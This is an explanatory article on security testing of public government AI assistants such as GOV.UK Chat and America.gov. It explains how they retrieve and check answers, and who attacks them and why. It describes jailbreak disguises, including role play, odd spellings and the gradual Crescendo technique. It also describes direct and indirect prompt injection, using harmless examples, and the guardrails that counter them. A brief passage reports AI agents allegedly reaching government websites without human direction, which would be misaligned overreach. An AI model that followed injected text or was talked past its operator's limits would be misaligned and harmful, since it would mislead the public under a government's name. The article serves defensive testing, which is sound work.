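# Security testing of public-facing government AI assistants before release

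## What is a government AI assistant, and how does it answer a question?

A government AI assistant, or government assistant, is a computer system, run by or for a public body, that answers the public's questions in ordinary language. People ask it things they would otherwise take to a helpline or a search box, such as how to register for a tax, what help a new parent can claim, or where to renew a passport. The United Kingdom, the United States, Romania and India each opened one to the public in 2026. Anyone can type anything into such a system, and its replies go out under a government's name, so a public body has good reason to organise attacks on its own assistant before release, which is called security testing. What the testers look for depends on how the assistant produces its answers.

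Government chatbots that predate this technology follow a script. Their designers write every reply in advance and arrange the replies as a tree. The user picks "tax" from a menu, then "self-employed", then "register", and the program displays the paragraph stored at the end of that branch. Some versions accept typed questions and look for keywords in them, but they can still only display a stored reply. Scripted chatbots therefore can't answer a question nobody foresaw, but they display only sentences that officials wrote.

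A government assistant uses a language model to write its answers. The model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and it composes new text a small piece at a time. After "The capital of France is", for example, it will almost certainly put "Paris". It can handle questions that nobody foresaw, however the user words or spells them. Unlike scripted answers, however, its answers reach the user before any official has read them.

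### One tax question in GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, the assistant in the British government's GOV.UK app, is a good example because its builders have published the steps it follows. The steps appear in *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), a transparency record, which is a form British public bodies use to explain their algorithmic tools. It was published by the Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The record dates from 7 October 2025 and covers a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. By June 2026, every user of the app could opt in to the assistant, but GDS had not updated the record, so details such as the model, Claude Sonnet 4 from the US company Anthropic, may have changed. A GDS blog post from May 2026, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, adds engineering detail but describes the same 2025 version.

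The sample question in the record is "How do I apply for a UTR?" A UTR, or Unique Taxpayer Reference, is the number the UK tax authority uses to identify a taxpayer.

First, ordinary code with no AI in it compares the question with a set of patterns for common types of personal data. Text with an @ sign in the middle and a full stop further on is probably an email address, and sixteen digits in a row are probably a payment card number. If the question matches any pattern, the system rejects it and informs the user. The UTR question matches none of them, so it passes.

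People do volunteer personal data. A reader with a visa problem left a passport number and an application number in a comment under the Government Digital Service (GDS) launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), and the page shows empty brackets in their place. A pattern check catches only data with a regular format, so it misses names and accounts of an illness. In the record, GDS accepts that some personal data will get past this check and relies on a later check of the answer, which it expects will "very likely" catch it.

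The system then saves the question in an encrypted database for 12 months, and a language model sorts it, a step the Government Digital Service (GDS) calls routing. The model chooses from a fixed set of response strategies. A greeting gets one kind of response, a request for personal advice gets another, and a genuine question about government guidance goes on to the search. According to GDS's engineering post, the model chooses a strategy by interpreting what the user wants rather than following a fixed decision path. This makes the router more flexible than a menu, but it also means the model can misinterpret the question before the system starts writing an answer.

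The system then searches for relevant GOV.UK content. GOV.UK holds over 700,000 pages. GDS excludes document types likely to contain personal data and content that does not suit a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000 pages. (GDS gave the figure as 80,000 in its 2026 launch announcement.) Software splits these pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks, about seven to a page. A second, smaller model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the question the same way and fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest. A passage about registering for Self Assessment, the British tax return, can therefore come up for the UTR question even if the wording differs. The system then applies weights for different document types to move current and relevant guidance up the list. Whenever an official publishes or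 edits a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the index, so an answer can change from one day to the next even if the model has not changed.

The language model now receives a single input that starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which the user does not normally see. GDS has not published the full text of its system prompt, but one instruction is to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance. The input also includes the user's question and the chunks, each with a description of its page and the headings above it. Earlier messages from the same conversation are included too, and the assistant uses them as context, according to the official guidance *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). The model then drafts a reply on how to get a UTR. Where the guidance covers only part of a question, GDS has the model give a partial answer and point to the closest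 matching page.

Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). As in the UTR example, the system first finds relevant documents, and the language model then writes its answer from them. RAG makes the model less likely to invent facts, because the prompt includes the relevant text, and it lets the user check the source. However, the model can still use what it learned in training. GDS instructs it not to, but that instruction is only a sentence in the prompt and doesn't remove what the model learned.

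Before the user sees a draft answer, GDS passes it through another language model, which looks for advice, unsuitable language or tone, and poor quality. This is a guardrail, a separate check that blocks unsuitable questions or answers. It should allow a draft that explains how to register for a UTR, but stop one that tells the user to give up self-employment and form a company, because that is advice. GOV.UK Chat also has a guardrail that blocks inappropriate questions before the model drafts an answer. If the question and the draft both pass, the user sees a short answer, links to the GOV.UK pages behind it and a reminder to check them.

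America.gov, the United States government's assistant, seems to work on the same principle, although its officials have described it differently. FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026) reports that Joe Gebbia, the US Chief Design Officer, called it "trained specifically on one official source of truth" at the launch. Gebbia also said that changes to government websites reach the assistant immediately, which suggests retrieval, because training a model on new text is slow and expensive. He said the underlying models are Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company.

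An outsider often cannot tell which part of such a chain produced a response. During its launch, America.gov began declining some questions, including whether President Trump had been impeached, on the ground that it could not respond to "political questions", according to Business Today's *Trump launches redesigned America.gov with AI chatbot* (2026). A new guardrail, a new line in the system prompt or a change to the router could have caused this. A tester needs to know which part was responsible because each fails in a different way.

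### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming

Deliberate attacks also begin in the bundle that the model receives. Its contents come from the operator, web pages and a stranger, but the model processes them all as one run of text. Labels can mark where each part starts and ends, but they do not give the operator's instructions a separate channel that other text cannot enter.

Prompt injection is text that the model wrongly treats as instructions. In the direct form, the user types this text. For example, someone might ask a tax assistant about filing deadlines and add a line, written to look like a new rule for the assistant, saying that all replies must rhyme. If the reply rhymes, the injection has worked. In the indirect form, the text is in a document or web page that the model reads. For example, someone might add an instruction for AI systems to end every answer with a soup recipe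 to a web page about garden allotments. When another user later asks about allotments, the assistant's search retrieves that page and the answer includes a soup recipe. This user typed nothing unusual and cannot see where the recipe came from.

A jailbreak is user input that makes the assistant produce output its operator has forbidden. For example, if the operator of the tax assistant has forbidden football predictions, a user might get one by asking for a short story in which a tax inspector forecasts the cup final. The term overlaps with "prompt injection", which refers to text being mistaken for an instruction rather than to the forbidden result. A direct injection can be used to jailbreak an assistant, but the football request works without posing as an instruction from anyone. An indirect injection can occur without a dishonest user.

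Public documents do not always distinguish between jailbreaking and prompt injection. In its record, the Government Digital Service (GDS) defines jailbreaking a little more broadly, as a user eliciting output outside the tool's intended use. It lists jailbreaking and inaccurate answers as risks, but not prompt injection. Testers may still have tried prompt injection, since GDS may have counted the direct kind as jailbreaking. The record does not show whether anyone tested for indirect injection.

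In red teaming, authorised testers attack a system to find its failures before others do. A red team for the imaginary tax assistant might ask for the football forecast in fifty different ways and record which ones succeed. The Government Digital Service (GDS) did such work on GOV.UK Chat with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team inside the British government, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's body for testing AI systems. GDS reports that AISI's testing and a separate IT security check both showed the assistant to be resilient overall but could not rule out a successful jailbreak. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) describes two pilots with the public, involving more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions. The pilots served a different purpose from red teaming, and although they also measured safety, they did so mainly among people who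 wanted an answer and were not trying to break the assistant.

### What an assistant can reach

A successful attack on an assistant that knows only public web pages may embarrass the government. The same attack on an assistant that can open a tax file may expose a person's income. How much an attack can achieve depends heavily on the access level, meaning what the assistant can reach, and there are three:

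- published guidance only, so that every user could in principle find the same text on a website;
- a person's own records, such as a tax balance, a refund or a benefit claim;
- the power to act on those records, for example by submitting a form or changing an address.

Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service, a federal technology unit, made much the same distinction in November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services* (2026) reports that she asked whether a chatbot is there to answer questions about refunds or to get a valid refund processed.

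GOV.UK Chat belongs at the lowest access level. It draws on published pages, and GDS states in the record that it does not make decisions or take actions for users. Users must sign in with a GOV.UK One Login account and then opt in, according to the government's press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026). Signing in does not by itself raise the access level, because it establishes who the user is without giving the assistant that user's records.

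Accounts of America.gov conflict. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026) relays a White House statement that users can sign in and, where the law and the technology allow, complete transactions on the site, but reporters who looked at the working product found less. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (2026) describes a way to sort through openly available information without an account. In November, FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) still called the site "mainly a switchboard" that answers questions and links to other federal sites. On that evidence, America.gov too works only from published information, except that it may use the user's approximate location, according to its privacy notice. Its officials plan to expand what the site can do, with passport applications due to begin in December 2026, so this classification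 may soon change.

Romania's tax authority, ANAF, has put its assistant, ANA, inside taxpayers' private online accounts. ANA gives only general information, and at first only about tax on rent from personal property and on income from independent activities, according to Marica (2026), in *Romania's tax authority ANAF launches virtual assistant for taxpayers*. It therefore also sits at the lowest level, even though it is placed alongside personal records. Marica also mentions "a limited set of responses" at launch, which could equally describe a script or a cautiously configured language model.

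India's Kar Saathi, on the Income Tax Department's filing portal, is the hardest of the four to classify. Anyone can ask it general questions without logging in. The newspaper Business Standard reports that for questions about a refund or a tax notice, the system "may require authentication" through an account linked to the taxpayer's permanent account number (PAN), India's taxpayer ID. It is unclear from the report whether the assistant then looks up the refund itself, which would give it access to personal records, or only sends the user to the right page of the portal. A tester would have to find out which is true before deciding what to attack.

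### The assistants now in service

Official pages confirm the dates and figures for GOV.UK Chat. The other rows come from press reports, though the figure of 29,000 websites is from America.gov itself (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*).

| Assistant and country | Launch | Reported scale or scope | Access level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat, United Kingdom | 26 March 2026 without publicity; official launch 14 May 2026 | Over 7,800 users and 15,000 questions by 14 May | Published guidance | Government Digital Service |
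| America.gov, United States | 29 September 2026 | Roughly 29,000 government websites | Published guidance | FedScoop |
| ANA, Romania | 26 January 2026 (announcement of test phase) | Tax on two kinds of personal income | General information, inside taxpayers' accounts | Marica |
| Kar Saathi, India | About April 2026 | Income tax questions in Hindi and English | Published guidance; personal records uncertain | Business Standard |

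The British assistant received only about 300 questions a day in the seven weeks before its official launch, whereas some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, according to the press release. The GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users that May (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*), so only one or two in every hundred had tried the assistant, which the Government Digital Service (GDS) had not yet advertised. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called it "experimental".

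America.gov launched with far more publicity and a wider mandate. The executive order that President Trump signed at the launch requires agencies to connect every online public service that reaches more than 100,000 users in 12 months. ExecutiveGov reports that the order exempts tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service and sensitive national security services.

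## Why would anyone attack a government assistant?

Most people who use a government assistant want an answer, but some want to make it misbehave. The Government Digital Service (GDS) counted 508 jailbreak attempts in its two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. The first pilot, on a website, drew 23,838 questions from 10,136 people. The second, in the GOV.UK app, drew 2,670 questions from 641 people. If each attempt was a single question, about 1.9% of the 26,508 questions were jailbreak attempts.

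That figure is rough, because GDS has not explained how it identified attempts. The 508 attempts could have come from 508 people who each tried once, or from a few dozen who tried repeatedly. GDS reports that its guardrails stopped all 508, but both counts exclude any attempt that nobody noticed.

Even a low rate produces many attempts once an assistant is busy. GOV.UK Chat received roughly 300 questions a day before its official launch, which would include about six attempts at the pilots' rate. An assistant that received as many questions as a busy government call centre receives calls would get about 1,900 attempts a day. The real rate could be higher or lower, since GDS recruited the people in the first pilot and other users may behave differently.

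GDS has not published anything about who made the attempts or why. Other evidence gives some idea of who has reason to try, which matters because attacks by casual pranksters and by criminal gangs require different kinds of test.

### Pranksters and the curious

Some people would attack a government assistant out of curiosity, and others as a prank to show their friends. Neither group needs money or much skill. Tricking commercial chatbots was already a hobby by 2023, when Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* described users who posted funny or disturbing outputs on social media until the companies banned them. Hobbyists also share their methods. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a study of how chatbots could help with spying, cites earlier research that found 131 online communities devoted to jailbreaks, on platforms such as Reddit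 and Discord. GOV.UK Chat and America.gov both run on commercial models, so a prankster may be able to reuse a method that someone else has already tried on the same model.

Banning people is harder for a government. America.gov has no user accounts to close. Even where users must sign in, as with GOV.UK Chat, a public body would probably struggle to justify banning a citizen from a public service over a joke.

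People who attack a government assistant usually want a screenshot of it saying something it shouldn't. In *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), a blog post about jailbreaking published the month the first pilot began, the Government Digital Service (GDS) admitted that it had already encountered jailbreaks in internal testing. It also reassured ordinary users that they were highly unlikely to see such output, because the assistant produces it only for people who try to force it. This is a fair point about jailbreaks, since the forbidden text appears on the attacker's own screen, but a screenshot can reach many more people and can leave out the earlier messages that led to the reply.

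Boasting that a site is secure makes a screenshot of it failing more valuable to an attacker. At the launch of America.gov, President Trump claimed that the site "cannot, in theory, be hacked into", then added that hackers "always figure a way", according to The New Republic's *Trump Casually Admits His New AI Tool Can Probably Be Hacked*.

One exchange that first day looked like a successful prank. When a user typed "play Minecraft", the site replied with a long poem about forms and ZIP codes, adapted from the video game's ending text. When asked about the poem afterwards, the chatbot denied writing it. Engadget's *The US government's new AI chatbot* concluded that the chatbot was "either hallucinating, lying or both".

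*Trump's New Government Chatbot Has a Secret Poem* (Adams, 2026) gives a more convincing explanation. The website RuntimeWire inspected the code that America.gov sends to visitors' browsers and found the whole poem stored there. When a visitor types the phrase, this code skips the language model and displays the stored text in small pieces, 55 milliseconds apart, so that it looks freshly written. This explains why everyone received the same 1,800 words, which a language model would be unlikely to produce, and why the model had no record of the poem, both of which had puzzled reporters. The poem was a joke someone had hidden in the website, so the episode is not evidence that users drew the assistant into an unrelated task.

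### Journalists and political opponents

Journalists may attack a government assistant to get a story, and political opponents may do it to find material to use against the government. Both have few more resources than the pranksters, but they have an audience, and a newsroom can ask the assistant the same question from several places on the same day. America.gov attracted both groups within hours.

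On 29 September 2026, the day of the launch, the Associated Press asked the America.gov assistant about subjects on which the president disagrees with his own government's documents. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) lists the replies. The assistant said that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election. It also said that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent global warming comes largely from human emissions. It called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order to rebrand the department as the Department of War.

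Democrats were delighted with the answers from the US government's new AI chatbot. Senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot with the words "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*. indy100's *Trump launches AI chatbot* reports that Senator Andy Kim asked about petrol prices and the Iran war, Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee asked who pays for tariffs, and the press office of California's governor publicised an answer about the state's economic growth.

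The answers then began to change. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election again, and the service refused to discuss "political questions". At about 9.15 the next morning, a reporter at the news site Axios asked who had won in 2020 and was told that the service did not provide political commentary, "including election results". Lotz (2026) reports in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* that an editor in New Jersey also got refusals, while a colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden had won. In Florida, the response depended on whether the user asked who won or what federal sources said about who won. By the time Axios published the article that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those of the first day.

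Other reporters' results conflict in the same way. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* reports that on 30 September the chatbot refused to answer when CNN journalist Daniel Dale asked whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. The same day, the news agency AFP asked a similar question about inflation under Biden and got a direct answer with official statistics.

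The articles do not establish that the White House made the chatbot stop answering, although some headlines stated this as fact. AFP's report, carried by The Straits Times, calls it unclear whether the administration had changed the settings, and the White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated". David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A language model's output is partly random, so it may sometimes answer and sometimes refuse a question that is borderline "too political". The site's two models may also treat the same question differently. America.gov keeps copies of some answers for up to two hours, so one user may see a new reply while another sees an old one.

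Chance does not fully explain the pattern. Several users who got answers on Tuesday got very similarly worded refusals on Wednesday, which suggests that someone had added or tightened an instruction or guardrail. But the original answers returned within a day, and the cause remains unknown. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, did not immediately respond when Axios asked about its guardrails.

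The users asked plain questions, and the assistant answered from published documents, as its operator had advertised. This was not a security breach, and the reports do not describe anyone obtaining private data, altering a government page or taking control of the system. It was not clearly a jailbreak either, because nobody outside the government knew what the operator had forbidden that morning. But once a ban on election results is in force, a user who rewords the question until the answer appears has jailbroken the assistant, even if the answer is true and comes from an official page. A tester therefore needs the operator's rules in writing before counting anything as a failure.

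The episode also shows that reacting to embarrassment can damage the service. On the first day, a user asked how many people would lose access to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, because of a recent law. The assistant cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034. The New Republic reports that a day later the assistant refused to estimate how legislation would change Medicaid "or other benefits". People who depend on such programmes have good non-political reasons to ask that question.

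### Fraudsters

Fraudsters want tax refunds and the personal details needed to claim them. They can spend far more on an attack than a prankster can because they expect a return. A case at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, shows how large that return can be.

The criminals first collected people's personal data outside HMRC, through phishing (messages that trick people into giving away their details), breaches at other organisations and the dark web. They then entered a person's existing online tax account, or opened a new one in that person's name, and used it to claim a repayment of tax collected under Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system by which British employers deduct income tax from wages. Many of the victims had no active online account in which they could have noticed the fraud, according to *HMRC loses £47m in fraudulent tax repayments* (2025), a report from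 ICAEW, the accountants' professional body.

HMRC identified the fraud in 2024 and told Parliament about it in June 2025. It estimated that the fraud had affected around 100,000 people and cost £47 million. Later that month its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, raised the estimate to £49 million, about £490 per person affected, in a letter summarised in the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HM Revenue and Customs on security and customer service* (2025). The government bore the loss, and Marks confirmed a year later that no customer had lost money, in the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2026* (2026), which also mentions a new Fraud Prevention Centre to deal with identity fraud.

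The criminals behind these frauds had enough of other people's data to pass as genuine taxpayers. HMRC denies that they breached its own systems. They did not go through an AI assistant either. HMRC does not mention one in its account of the method, and GOV.UK Chat cannot open a tax account.

It is hard to say how common such takeovers are. When a member of Parliament asked how many HMRC accounts had been compromised in each of the last three financial years, the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson replied that HMRC could not provide a full breakdown because different teams record cases in different systems (Tomlinson, 2026, *Revenue and Customs*). Without that count, nobody can tell from official figures whether a new assistant has made account fraud better or worse.

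An assistant that knows only published guidance gives a fraudster little that isn't already on the web, but its logs are more useful. The consumer organisation Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat keeps a user's conversations available for 90 days and holds logs for 12 months, and that the government stores this data separately from users' sign-in identities. The filter on questions blocks bank details and phone numbers but allows a salary. Someone who took over a user's app account might therefore learn what that person earns and which benefits they had asked about, which would help in writing a convincing phishing message.

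Attackers stand to gain much more from an assistant with greater access. An assistant that can open tax records could reveal the details that the HMRC fraudsters had to collect elsewhere. One that can submit forms could file the false claim itself, if a fraudster managed to impersonate the taxpayer or plant instructions in something the assistant reads. The HMRC criminals profited from opening new accounts for people who had none, which suggests that testers of a more powerful assistant should examine how it verifies a user's identity, as well as what users can get the model to write.

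### Hostile states and stray AI agents

A hostile state might want the records of particular people, such as officials or exiles. It might also want to spread false guidance during an emergency or make a rival government look incompetent. It can employ skilled staff for months without needing to recover the cost. The commercial models behind these assistants are also sold to other customers, so an attacker could practice on the same or a similar model elsewhere and try the government's version only once a method works. This practice wouldn't include the operator's own guardrails, but it would reduce the number of suspicious questions in the government's logs.

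GDS's accounts of its pilots and the press coverage of America.gov's launch do not mention an attack by a state. States are included as possible attackers because of what they could gain, and this reason is much stronger for an assistant with access to personal records than for one that repeats public web pages.

In 2026 an intruder appeared that fits none of these descriptions. It was an AI agent, a system in which a language model takes actions, such as opening web pages or running code, as well as writing text. According to Engadget, OpenAI acknowledged in the week of the America.gov launch that its agents had gained access to US and Australian government websites without human direction. Williams (2026) is more cautious in *ChatGPT Goes Rogue*, where he describes the infiltration of the US sites as alleged and warns that all may not be as it appears.

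The two articles give some reason to doubt that every attacker wants something from the government, although neither reports that the agents attacked a government assistant. An agent may reach a public website while doing some other task. It can send questions much faster than a person and at any hour, and it may cost little to run. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* cites research in which one model wrote jailbreaks for another without human help, so the time an attacker has to work is becoming a poor guide to how many attempts to expect.

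### What makes the assistant worth the trouble

Security staff call a system a high-value target if its data, its powers or the authority of its name make it worth unusual effort to attack. The government assistants now in service are valuable to attackers mainly for the authority of the government's name, because they have few powers and most of the information they hold is public.

A strange claim from America.gov looks like the position of the United States government, even though no official wrote it, whereas readers can dismiss the same claim from a commercial chatbot as one company's error. Schiff's joke worked because he could present a computer's answer as a statement by "someone in the Trump administration". A false answer about a rival's policy or a tax refund would look just as official.

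A single fault in a national assistant can also affect anyone in the country who asks about the same subject. If every town ran its own system, an attacker would have to find a separate weakness in each. To reach other users, though, an attack has to change what they see, for example through text planted in a page that the assistant retrieves. An ordinary jailbreak affects only the conversation in which it is used.

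Users of public services also have few alternatives, since a taxpayer who distrusts a tax authority's chatbot cannot switch to another authority the way a customer can change banks. Other channels exist, and HMRC answered 85.1% of calls in 2025–26, but it is steering people away from the telephone. HMRC (2026) reports in its performance update for October to December 2025 that automated and digital self-service handled 79.6% of customer interactions.

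Deadlines add to this dependence. British taxpayers had until midnight on 31 January 2026 to submit their returns for the 2024–25 tax year, and HMRC received 11.48 million by then, 97.25% of them online. An attacker who made an assistant refuse every question would do more harm in the last week of January than in June. GOV.UK Chat does not file returns, so losing it would not stop anyone from filing, but it would send worried people back to HMRC's telephone lines. Those lines failed four times in the year to June 2025, once for seven hours, because of suppliers' faults and not an attack.

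Finally, some assistants are valuable to attackers because they are close to tax records. Romania's ANA appears inside taxpayers' private accounts, and India's Kar Saathi is on the portal where people file their taxes. An attacker may see such an assistant as a possible way into those records even if it isn't connected to them. A user may also assume that the assistant already knows their circumstances, and trust its general answer as though an official had checked their file.

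### Who pays when an official answer is wrong

Ordinary errors show the harm a manipulated answer could do, because a person who relies on a wrong answer faces the same tax bill whatever caused the mistake. In 2026 Which? put common tax questions from its readers to GOV.UK Chat. Ruby Flanagan, the writer who ran the test, first asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. The assistant refused, and on the third attempt it explained that its draft had not met the content guidelines. She reworded the question as it suggested, and it refused again.

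The assistant did better on a question about tax on rental income. It correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave 5 October as the deadline for a new landlord to register. However, it did not mention that a landlord must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses, that mortgage interest is not a simple deduction, or that new digital reporting rules had applied since April 2026 to landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. When Flanagan asked about those rules directly, the assistant described them in detail.

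This fits GDS's own finding that the assistant's answers were 90% accurate. GDS says that when an answer fails, it is often because it covers only part of the question. Such an answer is hard to catch because every sentence in it may be true. A landlord with a large mortgage could follow the reply about rent exactly and still pay the wrong amount of tax.

The landlord would then have to pay, because according to Which?, a taxpayer who acts on a wrong answer from the chatbot still owes the correct tax and may also face a penalty. HMRC may be bound by its own bad advice, but only if it was reasonable to rely on that advice and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether the taxpayer would end up worse off. Which? thinks a user of GOV.UK Chat is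 unlikely to succeed with such a claim, because the app repeatedly tells people to check the linked guidance.

A false answer from a commercial assistant can be expensive too, but a shop that quotes the wrong price can settle the matter by honouring it. A tax office has much less freedom, because legislation sets what each person owes and an assistant's answer cannot change it.

In an older example, from March 2024, the American news site The Markup reported on MyCity, New York City's chatbot for business owners. It had told users that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in New York. The reporters had asked the sort of question a business owner might ask, without attacking the chatbot. If an employer had followed the answer about tips, workers would have lost money without ever using MyCity.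 The city kept it online with stronger warnings until Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced in January 2026 that he would shut it down.

### Do government assistants face more attacks than commercial ones?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison showing whether government assistants are attacked more than commercial ones. GDS compares GOV.UK Chat with widely used consumer assistants and reports that its own does better on questions about government, but that comparison measures accuracy, not attacks. No commercial count uses the same definition of an attempt as GDS's count of 508, so the 1.9% figure could be high, low or typical.

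Some of the evidence suggests that government assistants are not special targets. The 131 jailbreak communities formed around general-purpose chatbots, and the hobbyists whom Fortune described in 2023 were attacking commercial products. Identity fraud is not limited to tax offices either. Marks told members of Parliament that the HMRC fraud was "stuff that banks and others will also, unfortunately, experience", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC loses £47m in 'organised crime' attack on customer accounts*. A bank's assistant may well attract more fraudsters than GOV.UK Chat does, because it is more directly connected to people's money.

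The political attention that America.gov received is the best candidate for a pressure that commercial assistants seldom face. Senators and a governor's press office questioned the assistant, and they rarely do that with a retailer's chatbot. But this was one launch, by a president who attracts unusual scrutiny, and GOV.UK Chat opened to the public two months before its official launch with nothing similar on record. The claim that government assistants face special pressure therefore rests on reasoning about incentives and on single cases. A fair test would run a government assistant and a commercial one on the same model and count attack attempts per thousand questions by the same rule.

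## How do the attacks work, and what stops them?

An attacker can make GOV.UK Chat misbehave without breaking into a government computer. Text is usually enough, whether the attacker types it into the question box or gets it onto a page that the assistant retrieves. Even when an assistant reads only published guidance, text can make it produce forbidden output, go off topic, reveal its system prompt or give other people corrupted answers. A flood of questions can also run up its costs or make it unavailable. Most of these attacks exploit one weakness in language models.

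### Instructions and data in a single text

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C explains this weakness by comparing it with SQL injection, a much older one. He is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority.

Many websites keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site lets visitors look up a name, and builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types a piece of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it, and the visitor may be able to copy or change everything stored there. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The site sends a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as a name to look up and never runs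 it as a command.

A language model has no separate slot for outside text, because all its input arrives as one run of text. Developers can train the model to give the operator's instructions more weight, or mark where outside text begins and ends. The Government Digital Service (GDS) passes each chunk of guidance to the model in a labelled structure, although its stated reason is consistency, not security. Such labels can make an injection harder, but the model can still ignore them.

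Judging from how current models work, David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection can be. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Programmers can normally fix such a program, but he argues that a language model will always be open to the trick. He therefore advises developers to use ordinary code to restrict what the model can do, and to consider doing without a language model if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

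Limiting an assistant to published guidance already satisfies much of this advice. The main privilege an attacker could still exploit is the assistant's authority to speak for the government.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, gives similar guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's list for language model applications, published on 4 August 2026, puts prompt injection first for the third year running, despite relatively few recorded incidents. The ranking comes from practitioners, so it is better evidence of what worries engineers than of how often attacks succeed. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes the project's leaders as telling developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to design the rest of the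 system so that a fooled model cannot break anything important.

### Forbidden or embarrassing output

In a jailbreak, the attacker usually disguises a request that the model would refuse if asked plainly. *Explained* (Kumari, 2026) describes several disguises. The attacker may ask the model to play a character who is free of the usual rules, or may obscure the subject with odd spellings or a translation. In a technique that Microsoft named Crescendo, the attacker begins with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden subject. Microsoft found that Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

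These disguises work because developers want the model to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones, and these aims can conflict. A model learns to refuse largely from examples, and a new disguise may not resemble any of them closely enough. No developer has solved this problem, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude, the family that GOV.UK Chat uses, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts against 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful results, a rate of roughly 3.4%.

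AISI's testers were trying to get seriously dangerous help, such as instructions for weapons. An attacker who gets that from a government assistant could probably have got it from a commercial chatbot built on the same model, so the extra harm is mostly to the government's reputation.

GOV.UK Chat checks both the user's question and the draft answer, as its developers describe in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (2026). First, a language model checks the question for signs of a jailbreak attempt and returns a pass or a fail. After the assistant drafts an answer, another call to a language model compares the draft with a numbered list of rules. This returns "False" if the draft breaks none of them, or "True" followed by the numbers of the rules it breaks. Ordinary software then converts these numbers into names that the developers recognise. GDS keeps the rules private, but the page gives personal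 data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal as examples of what they exclude.

*Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of the decision, explains that they added the check on the draft because red teaming had exposed several problems that the developers did not believe they could solve by rewording the system prompt.

Suppose a user asks for a scene from a play in which a fictional civil servant insults a minister. The question check may detect the role play and return a fail. If the fictional setting hides the user's purpose and the question passes, the draft will still contain the insult, which the rule on political rhetoric should catch.

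Gradual attacks are harder to catch because each message may look innocent on its own. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes a check on "the user's question" but does not specify whether it also covers earlier messages. If it covers only the latest one, a gradual attack is more likely to get through. Some embarrassing exchanges break no rule. For example, a user can put an insulting assumption into a question about benefits, receive an ordinary answer about eligibility and post a screenshot in which the government seems to accept the insult. A check on the draft would find nothing wrong with that answer.

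### Requests outside the subject

An attacker can also ask for something harmless but unrelated to government, such as a homework essay or computer code. GOV.UK Chat runs on a general-purpose model that can write both. If the assistant complies, the public pays for the answer, which appears under the government's name without an official page to support it.

The question router is the main defence here. According to the Government Digital Service, its purposes include stopping the system from answering harmful or irrelevant queries and offering users a constructive way forward when the assistant can't help. The router can therefore divert a request for a homework essay before the assistant searches for guidance. If the request gets through, the search will probably find little of use for the essay, and the system prompt includes an instruction to answer only from what the search finds.

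Mixed requests are harder. A user might ask for the Self Assessment deadline and a cup final prediction in the same message. If the router classifies the message as a tax question, the football request may reach the model too.

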